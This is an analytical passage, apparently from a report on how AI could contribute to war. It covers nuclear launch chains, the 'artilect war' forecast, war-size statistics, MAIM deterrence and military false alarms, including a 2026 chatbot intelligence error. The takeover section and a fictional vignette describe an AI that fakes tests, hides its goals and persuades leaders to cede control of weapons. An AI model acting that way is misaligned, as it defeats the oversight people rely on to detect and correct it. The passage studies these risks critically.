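Nuclear states also have strong reasons to keep people in charge. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders would never surrender their most important decision to software, least of all authoritarian leaders, who guard their power most closely. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests published by the Chinese armed forces found none about nuclear decisions, although a secret project would presumably not appear among them. AI Frontiers adds that nuclear weapons are meant for large targets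 chosen in advance, so armed forces gain little from AI that finds moving ones. This is true of attacks on cities and fixed bases, but a strike meant to disarm a rival would have to find every mobile launcher.

Leaders can rely on a machine's advice even if they keep the final decision. According to Futurism, the researcher Jacquelyn Schneider has heard senior American commanders ask for a tool that would draw on the results of war games during a crisis. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico that the Pentagon appeared to have no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command and control. Without such guidance, much depends on the judgment of individual commanders and contractors.

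### Which routes run through the launch chain

Of the six routes, only automated decision-making requires AI in the launch chain, the people and systems that turn a warning into a launch order and carry it out. It is probably the least likely route, at least while states trust their hidden weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons because command and control has strict safeguards. They said this could change if AI became part of the decision chain or gained unauthorised access to it.

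That finding is reassuring about the risk of machines launching weapons, but much less so about the risk of people acting on false information from machines. A president who orders a strike because of a false warning is using the launch chain as its designers intended, so pledges of human control do not cover this case. They also do not stop a rival from searching for submarines, or a hacker from entering a network that carries both nuclear and conventional messages.

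A misread warning in a crisis is the most worrying of these routes for the near future, because it requires no technical breakthrough and no change in who may order a launch. Submarine tracking could matter more in the long run, since it would make leaders less confident that they can safely wait. The Arms Control Association recommends that nuclear states move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This would help against several routes, because a blank radar screen or a forged video is far less dangerous when a government has a day to find out what happened. It would also work even if the states could not agree on what AI may do.

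## Predictions of a war over superhuman AI

The routes to nuclear war described so far need only today's AI or improvements on it. Some writers look further ahead, to AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. They expect people to fight over whether to build it, governments to fight over who gets it first, or the AIs themselves to fight.

### The "artilect war"

Hugo de Garis made one of the most extreme predictions in his 2008 paper *The Artilect War*, when he was running an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in China. He argued that a war over "artilects", his word for artificial intellects with godlike abilities, would break out in the second half of this century and kill billions of people.

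De Garis based his estimate of those abilities on hardware. He calculated that the human brain performs up to 10¹⁶ operations a second, from 100 billion neurons with 10,000 connections each, all signalling up to 10 times a second. A hand-held computer that stored one bit on every atom might manage 10⁴⁰, a trillion trillion times as many. He expected this density by about 2020, but no such computer exists. Raw speed is also a poor measure of intelligence, as he partly accepted. The supercomputers of 2008 were close to his figure for the brain but far from intelligent. But his argument for war only requires people to believe that the machines would be far more capable than humans, whatever the exact factor.

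De Garis expected humanity to divide into "Cosmists", who want to build artilects, and "Terrans", who fear that artilects would exterminate us. A third group, the "Cyborgs", would try to become artilects by adding machinery to their own brains, and the Terrans would treat them as Cosmists.

The Terrans would have a reason to strike first, because people could not defeat artilects once they existed. De Garis thought the Terrans would accept killing a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. The Cosmists could foresee an attack and would arm themselves. He expected the conflict to begin between rival political parties and escalate to arson at robot factories and the assassination of company heads. Finally, the Terrans would seize a world government and begin a purge, and the Cosmists would fight back.

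De Garis based his prediction of such a bitter split on votes he held at his own lectures. He asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, and neither side usually got more than about 60 per cent. People who attend a lecture on artilects are not a representative sample of humanity, and a divided vote is weak evidence that anyone would kill over the question. De Garis also reported that most of these people felt torn, as he did himself, which would make them less likely to fight for either side.

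It is also unclear who would fight for the Terrans. De Garis expected the American and Chinese defence ministries to become firmly Cosmist, because neither could let the other get ahead in intelligent machines. That would set the world's two biggest military spenders against the Terrans. He avoided this problem by assuming that a world government would probably exist by mid-century and that the Terrans could take it over, but no such government is in prospect.

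### Where the billions come from

De Garis took his death toll from a graph of three past wars: the Napoleonic Wars with 1 million dead, the First World War with 20 million and the Second with 50 to 100 million. He extended the trend to the late 21st century. The paper gives no formula, but his result is easy to reproduce. In the 130 years from 1815 to 1945, the toll on his graph grew between 50-fold and 100-fold. The same growth over another 130 years, to 2075, gives a range of:

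50 million × 50 = 2.5 billion

100 million × 100 = 10 billion

The upper figure is more than the number of people now alive. The forecast also depends heavily on its first data point, the death toll of the Napoleonic Wars, which many historians put at several million. If the true number was five million, the growth was only 10-fold to 20-fold, and the forecast falls to between 500 million and 2 billion deaths.

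The choice of wars matters even more. Each war on the graph was deadlier than the one before, so a line through them can only go up. De Garis left out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed perhaps 20 million people between 1850 and 1864, about as many as the First World War did half a century later. If the graph began earlier, the line might be flatter still. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, give a middle estimate of 13 million deaths for a rebellion in eighth-century China, though they warn that the true figure could be a tenth of that. By their count, no conflict has killed more than 19 per cent of the world's people, whereas two billion deaths today would be about 24 per cent.

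The trend has also not held since 1945. It reaches 500 million deaths by the early 2020s on de Garis's figures, but no war since the Second World War has killed as many people as the First.

### The statistics of large wars

A better method uses all the wars on record, including the small ones. In the 1940s Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, proposed that the sizes of wars follow a power law. Under a power law, most events are small, but enormous ones happen far more often than under a bell curve. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, points out that if the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

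Clauset tested Richardson's idea in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and described the results again in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). He used records of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A power law fitted the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths:

likelihood of a war with x battle deaths ∝ x^(−1.53)

The margin of error on the exponent is 0.07. To get the chance of a war with x deaths or more, one adds up the likelihoods of all the larger wars, which changes the exponent from −1.53 to −0.53. So if a war is at least as deadly as the Second World War, the chance that it is at least ten times as deadly is about 30 per cent:

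10^(−0.53) ≈ 0.30

The margin of error makes this anything from 25 to 35 per cent. Clauset also estimated that a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War would happen about once in 161 years on average. One ten times as deadly would then come about once in 540 years:

161 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 540

Other researchers also find that enormous wars are less rare than one might hope. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller calculated that a war that has passed 1,000 battle deaths has a 2 per cent chance of becoming as devastating to combatants as the First World War. According to Ohio State University's Mershon Center, he put the chance of it surpassing every international war of the past two centuries at about 1 per cent. Cirillo and Taleb studied 565 conflicts over 2,000 years and included civilian deaths where historians had recorded them. Their results imply that a war at least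 as deadly as the Second World War would have a little over a 20 per cent chance of being ten times as deadly, compared with Clauset's estimate of 30 per cent.

Cirillo and Taleb's curve, taken literally, gives wars an infinite average death toll, so they capped the toll at the world's population. After adjusting past death tolls for population growth, they estimated that wars with more than 145,000 deaths should kill about 37 million people on average, roughly twice the historical average. The historical average is probably too low because the rarest and largest wars, which would raise it most, may not have happened yet. Estimates of D, the average toll of a great war, are therefore also likely to be too low if they rely on past wars alone.

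None of this work supports de Garis's rising trend. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in how often large wars occur. Clauset simulated two centuries of war under rules that never changed. Runs of large wars as dense as the one from 1914 to 1939 appeared in about 11 per cent of the simulations, and periods as calm as 1940 to 2003 in about 62 per cent. Both the world wars and the calmer decades since could therefore be due to chance. Clauset calculated that the calm would have to last about another century before anyone could conclude from statistics alone that war had become rarer.

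### Why the 30 per cent is a weak forecast

No other war in Clauset's data was as large as the Second World War, so any estimate for larger wars has to be extrapolated from smaller ones. Curves other than a power law fit the same data about as well, and some of them imply that enormous wars are much rarer. A power law also has no upper limit, but the number of available soldiers limits battle deaths in a real war. The Second World War had 16.6 million battle deaths in these records, and ten times as many would be 166 million, several times the number of people who now serve in all the world's armed forces.

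Counting only battle deaths has the opposite problem of understating wars that kill many civilians. The Second World War killed 60 to 80 million people in all, including civilians. A nuclear or biological war would kill mostly civilians, so it could be by far the worst war in history and still look moderate in Clauset's data.

Clauset also calculated a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths. But he told Nautilus, a science magazine, that "no one should use the likelihood of these events as predictions." He used the calculation to test whether the rules governing how often wars of a given size happen had always been the same. If they had, a war that large should probably have happened already, so he concluded that the rules must have changed before the 19th century. Superhuman AI might well change them again. Past wars would then be a poor guide even to whether wars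 would get larger or smaller.

How wars grow may be more useful for thinking about AI. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) tracked annual battle deaths in conflicts from 1946 to 2008. They found that large wars became large mainly by escalating. Long wars were not necessarily deadly, and a conflict's annual deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold as to fall tenfold. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but wars between states had a persistent risk of growing.

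De Garis predicts a worldwide civil war, so this finding counts slightly against his prediction and makes a war between states over AI more worrying. But the contrast is uncertain because the escalation data included only 22 wars between states or between a state and a group outside its borders.

### Two AIs at war

A war between superhuman AIs might end before anyone could count the dead. Zweibelson's article for Marine Corps University Press opens with a "fictional vignette" in which an American company announces superhuman AI in late 2026 and China follows in 2027, partly through theft. The US government seizes the American systems, and policymakers agree that no such AI may harm a human being of any nationality.

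For three years, both countries prosper. The American AI speeds up cancer research, makes nearly everyone rich and builds a defence that makes incoming nuclear missiles harmless. It also urges American leaders to give it control of every defence system, arguing that nothing else can stop China's AI. It takes control on 27 May 2030. Within 12 hours, the Chinese AI concludes that an attack is almost certain and attacks first. The two AIs destroy each other and virtually all advanced technology within hours, leaving people to live much as they did in the seventeenth century.

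Neither AI harms anyone directly, but if a real collapse of this kind happened and people could not restore any of the lost technology, billions would starve, more than in any nuclear famine that climate scientists have modelled. The seventeenth-century world supported roughly 600 million people. More than eight billion are alive today, and most of them depend on artificial fertiliser, powered transport, and electric pumps for water.

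Zweibelson doesn't explain how the machines would do so much physical damage so fast. An AI could disable equipment connected to a network, but an old tractor or a hand pump has no software to attack. Engineers and their textbooks would survive. A country that lost its power grid would be in terrible trouble for years, but it could build another.

Zweibelson gives more attention to why the AIs would fight. He draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a single AI that takes control of a society and then of the world. He argues that such an AI would not tolerate a rival, so it would try to eliminate any competitor about to emerge. But mutual destruction is bad for both AIs, whatever their goals. Two very capable machines should be able to see this and might strike a bargain instead. War would still be possible if neither could trust the other to keep a promise, or if each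 believed that whoever struck first would win. In Zweibelson's story both AIs lose, so the belief about striking first would have to be badly wrong.

Elsewhere in the article, "phantasmal war" means an attack on a society's shared sense of reality. An AI could flood social media with convincing fakes, bring down financial markets and leave soldiers unsure whom they were fighting, or whether there was a war at all. Zweibelson thinks the losers might never realise they had lost. That makes the idea hard to test, because even a lack of evidence for an attack would be consistent with it.

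### Attacking to stop a rival

Governments might go to war before anyone builds a superhuman AI. Zweibelson suggests that such an AI may be the only emerging threat that some societies would regard as grounds for a nuclear first strike. The leading country might be vulnerable only briefly, before it could turn its success into military power. De Garis's Terrans reason the same way, but here the attackers would be states with real arsenals. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that great powers fearing subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars.

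Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) developed this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran the company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superhuman AI, so each would threaten to wreck the other's project. If both sides understood this, neither would rush to build superhuman AI. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

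The attacks could range from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists data centres and their energy infrastructure as possible targets. Hendrycks and his co-authors see MAIM as a way to keep the peace, but war could follow if one side ignored the threat, or if an attack drew a larger response than the attacker expected.

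The comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading in one important way. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which would be hard to miss. Under MAIM, a state has to attack first, in response to a research programme, and judge for itself how close that programme is to success.

A simplified rule shows what such a decision would depend on. Suppose leaders think that domination by a rival would be as bad as nuclear war, and ignore every other cost. They would then gain by attacking if:

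chance that the rival's AI would let it dominate × chance that the attack prevents this > chance that the attack leads to nuclear war

With invented figures of 20, 50 and 5 per cent, attacking looks better than waiting, because 10 per cent is more than 5:

0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10

If the leaders put the chance of domination at only 2 per cent, the left side falls to 1 per cent and they would do better to wait. Critics of MAIM have questioned each part of this calculation.

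**Domination.** Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* summarises why Hendrycks and colleagues expect the first country with superhuman AI to gain a decisive advantage. It could use the AI to build still better AI, improve its cyber weapons and battlefield strategy, and speed up military research. In a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon disputes that this would be enough against a nuclear power. He argues that nobody could test a disarming strike under realistic conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect its networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. A perfect missile defence would face similar problems. So even a country with a huge lead in AI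 could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

Fearon's case is persuasive for the years when human engineers can still judge what is feasible. It is harder to assess if an AI does weapons research far better than people do, because it might use methods that no one has thought of. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AI, whether or not they are correct. Even if Fearon is right, a government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might decide that it had to attack first.

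**Observation.** Leaders would also need to know how far a rival had progressed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they often could not. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not a new algorithm that makes the same computers far more capable. One country could therefore miss a real breakthrough and lose its chance to respond. Or it could mistake ordinary work for a rush to build superhuman AI and attack, which is the more direct route to an unnecessary war.

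Because of this uncertainty, Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before superhuman AI arrives, so a faster and more open race could make the world safer by shortening that period. Miles Brundage, by contrast, sees speed itself as the danger, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal also requires the race to be open as well as fast, but countries that are racing have good reasons to hide what they are doing.

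**Sabotage and escalation.** Developers would protect their projects if they expected sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend only on threats of missile attack. Under the rule above, hacking would then be unlikely to succeed, and a missile attack would carry a much higher risk of nuclear war. Better security, which is desirable for other reasons, could therefore make MAIM more dangerous.

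Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that states would be tempted to sabotage threatening projects anyway, and that the right measures could turn this temptation into stable deterrence. Mueller lists three ways to discourage attacks: protecting AI facilities so that an attack would probably fail, threatening to retaliate, or offering rivals something that makes peace more attractive, such as access to the technology. Retaliation is the least dependable against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish.

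Attacks on nuclear programmes are the nearest precedent for an attack on a rival's AI programme. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and one in Syria in 2007 without starting a war, but neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, when China already had a few weapons, but neither country attacked. The United States and China, the most likely rivals over superhuman AI, can each retaliate with nuclear weapons, which makes an open attack by either much less likely than covert sabotage. These precedents are only a rough guide, because superhuman AI could make a rival's nuclear arsenal useless, which nuclear bombs never threatened to do.

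A preventive war over AI would probably kill people mainly with existing nuclear weapons, while the sabotage that preceded it might kill very few. The argument is therefore about how likely a major war is, and adds little to estimates from physical models of how destructive it would be.

### AI takeover through military systems

In another scenario, an AI uses the weapons people have given it against them. Researchers call an AI misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Such an AI might seize weapons, even if it did not hate anyone, because people could otherwise switch it off or interfere with its goals.

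The argument starts with the same competition that drives the flash war. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how militaries could cede authority to AI through steps that might each look reasonable on their own. Eventually, officers might no longer understand the system well enough to overrule it, or have enough trained crews to fight without it. In Zweibelson's story, the American AI speeds up this process by telling leaders that only it can protect them.

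For a takeover to follow, several more things must be true:

- the AI has a lasting goal that conflicts with human control, and can plan towards it;
- it behaves well until it has enough power, so that tests don't reveal the goal;
- it controls enough weapons, directly or through other AIs that cooperate with it;
- people can't disconnect it, destroy it or defeat it with the forces they still control.

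The second condition makes a military AI different from earlier weapons. A nuclear bomb can't change its purpose, as Zweibelson observes, but a superhuman AI might turn against its operators in ways they could not detect. He quotes the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that nobody knows when an AI will realise it has a reason to fake a test and appear less capable than it is. If an AI did this, a long record of obedience would be weak evidence of safety. But the argument alone doesn't show that any particular AI is hiding something, since an honest AI would pass the same tests.

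An automated army would also remove a safeguard against coups, which is soldiers' ability to refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, and the coup collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Drones would carry out such an order unless someone had designed them to refuse it. The danger exists even without a misaligned AI, because a general or president who controlled the machines could also use them to seize power.

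Armed forces would be hard for one AI to take over. They buy equipment from many suppliers, run it on incompatible software and keep some of their most important networks isolated. Governments also have strong reasons not to let any one system control everything, and especially not to let one control nuclear weapons. These barriers could weaken, since commanders often want their systems to share data and act together. They would also matter less if many weapons ran on copies of the same model, because the copies might share a hidden goal.

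Today's drones depend on workers to build them, charge them, load them and replace their parts, so an AI that attacked those workers would soon run out of weapons. It could try to win quickly and then threaten or bribe people into working for it, or it could wait until robots could do most of the work. RAND's study of extinction similarly concluded that an AI would have to get help from people or manage without them. A takeover through military systems therefore looks much harder in a world with a few autonomous weapons than in one with automated factories, mines and power stations.

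Another objection is that a superhuman AI might gain power more easily through money, persuasion or hacking than with weapons, since a battle would alert everyone. If so, keeping AI out of weapons would not prevent a takeover, though it would still deny the AI one quick way to win. Experts' estimates of the chance of a takeover differ widely partly because they disagree about these assumptions.

An AI takeover could make war more destructive as well as more likely. Governments usually stop fighting when they have got what they want or can't bear further losses. An AI might want nothing that survivors could offer, and it might lose nothing by killing its opponents. Armed forces could make such a war harder to start by keeping crews trained to fight without AI, using systems from several developers and giving people a way to disconnect weapons without relying on the AI's own software. Even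 if no AI ever turned against its owners, these precautions would help with ordinary software faults, which are much more common.

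## Accidents and false alarms with automated systems

Ordinary faults have already brought armed forces close to using weapons by mistake, and some have killed people. The older cases involve radars, satellites and early computers, but people had to decide whether to believe information from a machine, as they do with AI, and often had only minutes to do so.

### Two false nuclear alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command in Colorado, showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon, its backup command post and the headquarters of the American bomber force. Missile crews went on higher alert. About ten fighters took off, and the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him. Officers then contacted the radar and satellite stations directly. None of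 the stations had detected a launch, and after about six minutes the officers concluded that there was no attack.

A training scenario got into NORAD's live warning system, and the computers displayed it as a real attack. Several command posts showed the same attack, but their agreement didn't confirm it because they all got their data from the same source. NORAD moved its testing to a separate site, but in June 1980 a faulty chip worth less than a dollar set off new false alarms, and bomber crews started their engines.

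The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when its early-warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, refused to report the warning as a confirmed attack. Arab News recounts that he reasoned a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the alarm.

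Nobody knows whether Petrov's decision prevented a mistaken nuclear strike, though Arab News states that it did. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and more senior officers could have waited for ground radars, which would have detected nothing. But they would have had only minutes left by then and might not have waited. Petrov said "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," and believed that nobody would have questioned a report of an attack.

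Petrov's reasoning would have failed in 1979, when the screens showed the kind of massive attack he expected from a real first strike. The officers in 1979 used a better test. They checked what the radar and satellite stations had detected, which did not depend on how plausible the attack looked.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The airliner was climbing on a normal route, but the ship's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter diving towards them and got no answer when they called it on the radio. About seven minutes after take-off the ship fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on the plane.

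The ship's air-defence system, Aegis, was among the most advanced of its day, and it correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But one operator reported a military code, probably from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and others called out a falling altitude. The captain's large screens did not show altitude, so he relied on the crew's reports. The Navy's inquiry blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew expected an attack and interpreted the data to match.

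Iran accused the United States of killing the passengers deliberately, but it did not attack in return. About two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Some historians think the shootdown contributed to that decision, because Iran's leaders feared that the United States was about to join the war on Iraq's side.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can identify incoming missiles and fire at them with little human help. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

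On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal was not working. Much of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew could not easily check with other units. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad. It also found that Patriot crews had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little training in recognising false alarms. If the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

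According to Scharre's *Army of None*, commanders then tried to make the system safer by keeping launchers on standby. On 2 April another false missile track appeared, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. It hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

Even very rare errors like these can become likely when a system has enough chances to make them. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties over about 60 Patriot units. The units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny failure rate would have led to some deaths.

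### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false and had come from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

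According to Ynetnews's summary of CNN's findings, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot some intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly identified the cargo. Such errors, in which an AI produces false information that sounds credible, are called hallucinations.

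The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Officials looked closely at the report only shortly before the operation, when they found the chatbot's mistake. They called off the boarding, and according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the ship continued on its commercial voyage.

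This account comes entirely from people CNN did not name. Four of them described the plan to intercept the ship, but news reports differ on how many support the more dramatic details. BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs* attributes the preparations for an armed boarding to two sources. 444.hu's *Az amerikai hadsereg majdnem háborúba keveredett Kínával* (2026), in Hungarian, attributes the preparations to several sources and the claim that aircraft were in the air to another. Ynetnews attributes both details to all four. The claim about the aircraft may therefore depend on one person. The many other outlets that carried the story were repeating CNN, so they add no more confirmation than the extra screens did in 1979.

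The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the episode. It did not answer CNN's questions, and neither did the Pacific headquarters. A Defense Department official later told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning" and is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs" (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*).

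Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called for the inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate. Their letter also covers a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. The letter cites a press report and refers only to a "potential AI-hallucination".

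CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The distinction may matter less than it seems, because a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools were mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick", as Hindustan Times reports in *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. CNN also could not establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that its destination is unknown. Without knowing the cargo, outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot misread an ambiguous item, such as a pump with both civilian and nuclear uses, or invented a nuclear link. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has said what checks the report went through before it reached the operation's planners, or whether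 the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced an error.

It is also unclear why officials examined the report when they did. The military may always review the evidence before boarding a foreign ship as a safeguard against such errors, or officials may have caught this one by luck because one officer happened to be suspicious.

### Machine errors, misplaced trust and haste

The original error came from the machines in 1983, in both Patriot shootdowns and in the case of the Chinese ship. In 1979 the computers worked, but someone had let false data into them. On the Vincennes the crew made the mistake even though the computer was right, which is evidence against the view that human control is enough to prevent accidents. A program that warned the captain that the aircraft was climbing might have saved 290 lives.

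In the Tornado case, misplaced trust did the most to make a machine's error fatal. The crew could have overruled the software, but their training had given them little reason to. Automation bias seems to have misled the analyst in 2026 too, but the commanders who received the report may not have known that a machine was involved. The analyst had used AI to format the finding like any other report, and officers normally have good reason to trust that format because it suggests that an analyst has checked the evidence. The formatting hid the machine's role, the one fact that might have made them suspicious.

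Haste had different causes in these incidents. The Vincennes was in a gun battle, and the Patriot crew thought a missile was about to hit them. The cargo ship would have taken days to cross an ocean, so there was probably time to ask for the manifest and read it. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI puts analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, and younger analysts may be more inclined to trust it. One source said AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Officials also said the military and intelligence agencies have no single set of rules for verifying what AI produces.

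The alarms of 1979, 1983 and 2026 all ended without deaths, and in each case somebody had doubts before anyone used force. In 1979 and 2026, people checked the evidence behind the warning. In 1983, Petrov had less evidence and relied mostly on judgment. The crews in the Gulf and Kuwait had too little time to check, or did not realise they needed to. This fits the flash war argument. But in 2026 people had more time and still nearly acted on a false report, so slowing down helps only if someone uses the time to check.

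### Whether the ship "almost started a war"

One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war." Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction. The Maritime Executive, by contrast, expected a boarding to cause a serious diplomatic incident with China, and calls the actual result "merely a misuse of resources" because officials caught the mistake in time.

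For a boarding to lead to war, the ship's crew or a Chinese warship would probably have had to resist, or people would have had to die. China would then have had to respond with force, and both governments would have had to keep escalating after they learned that the cargo was harmless.

The United States had recently seized Chinese goods at sea without a military response. In November 2025 an American special operations team boarded a ship several hundred miles off Sri Lanka, took cargo believed to be going from China to Iran, and let the ship sail on, according to TRT World's *US forces intercept ship, seize cargo destined for Iran from China*. In April 2026 an American destroyer disabled an Iranian-flagged ship, the Touska, near the Strait of Hormuz, and Marines took control of it. China expressed "concern" and urged restraint, according to A News's *China says ‘concerned’ over US intercepting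 Iranian ship in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). After an American politician claimed that the ship had carried missile chemicals from China, China's foreign ministry objected to any "malicious association" with it, according to Xinhua's *China opposes malicious association after U.S. seizes ship in Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

China would presumably have reacted more strongly to the boarding of a Chinese ship. In the closest precedent, in 1993, American intelligence wrongly indicated that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying materials for chemical weapons to Iran. The United States kept the ship out of port for 24 days, until an inspection found nothing. No AI was involved, and no fighting followed. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after intelligence officers mistook the building for a Yugoslav military agency. The bombing led to furious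 protests in China but not to war.

China's armed forces are much stronger now than in the 1990s, and the United States was already fighting nearby, so these precedents are only somewhat reassuring. Still, "almost started a war" overstates the evidence. If CNN's sources are right, the false report nearly caused an armed confrontation with a nuclear power, which could have grown into a war, though nobody knows how likely that was.

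The reaction in China to the story was also restrained. Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who called for the two countries to set up ways to keep technical failures from becoming security crises. Shen said they could do this without sharing algorithms or military models.

### What near misses can show

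A near miss can prove that a particular kind of failure is possible. The 1979 incident showed that a training exercise can look like a real attack to the people in charge. If CNN's account is accurate, the incident it describes showed that a chatbot's error can reach forces that are about to act on it.

Near misses are much weaker evidence of how often such failures would end in war. The alarms of 1979, 1983 and 2026 all ended peacefully, but suppose that each had a 63 per cent chance of starting a war. All three would still have ended peacefully about 5 per cent of the time:

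(1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05

So by the usual statistical standard, three lucky escapes cannot even rule out odds worse than a coin toss. A longer list gives a very different answer. A US Senate inquiry counted 147 false alarms in the 18 months to June 1980 that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way. None led to war, and a 2 per cent chance for each would have made that outcome equally unlikely:

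(1 − 0.02)¹⁴⁷ ≈ 0.05

But most of those alarms were probably far less dangerous than the one in 1979, so one can infer little from the lower figure about a bad alarm in a crisis. The result also depends on which events one counts, and nobody has a complete list. Governments keep many incidents secret, and journalists mostly hear of those that alarmed somebody enough to talk. One of CNN's sources said that the error about the Chinese ship was not an isolated case. Errors that an analyst spots within a minute rarely become known. The famous cases are therefore more frightening than the typical error, though some serious ones may also remain secret.

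People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same incident. An optimist would say the 1979 false alarm shows that checks work, since officers found the error within minutes and nobody came near to launching a missile. A pessimist would point out that the fighters and the president's command plane had already taken off, and that the next false alarm could come during a war. One way to judge between these readings is to count the safeguards that remained when the error was caught. In 1979, the president was not yet involved and would still have had to order a launch. In 1983, Petrov's superiors and the ground radars remained. In the case of the Chinese ship, the last check before the boarding caught the error, though several more things would have had to go wrong before a war.

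A better estimate would include unnoticed errors as well as famous ones. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service, within five months, and entered tens of millions of prompts. If one prompt in a million led to a dangerous error that nobody caught, there would already have been dozens. The inspectors general could test this by checking a random sample of intelligence reports written with AI against their original sources. That would measure how often false reports get through, though not how often one would lead to war.

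## What AI has changed in current wars

Armed forces have used AI heavily in the recent wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, attacked each other with hundreds of drones in May 2025. These conflicts are the only direct evidence of how AI affects the speed and scale of fighting and whether it makes fighting spread.

### Drones in Ukraine

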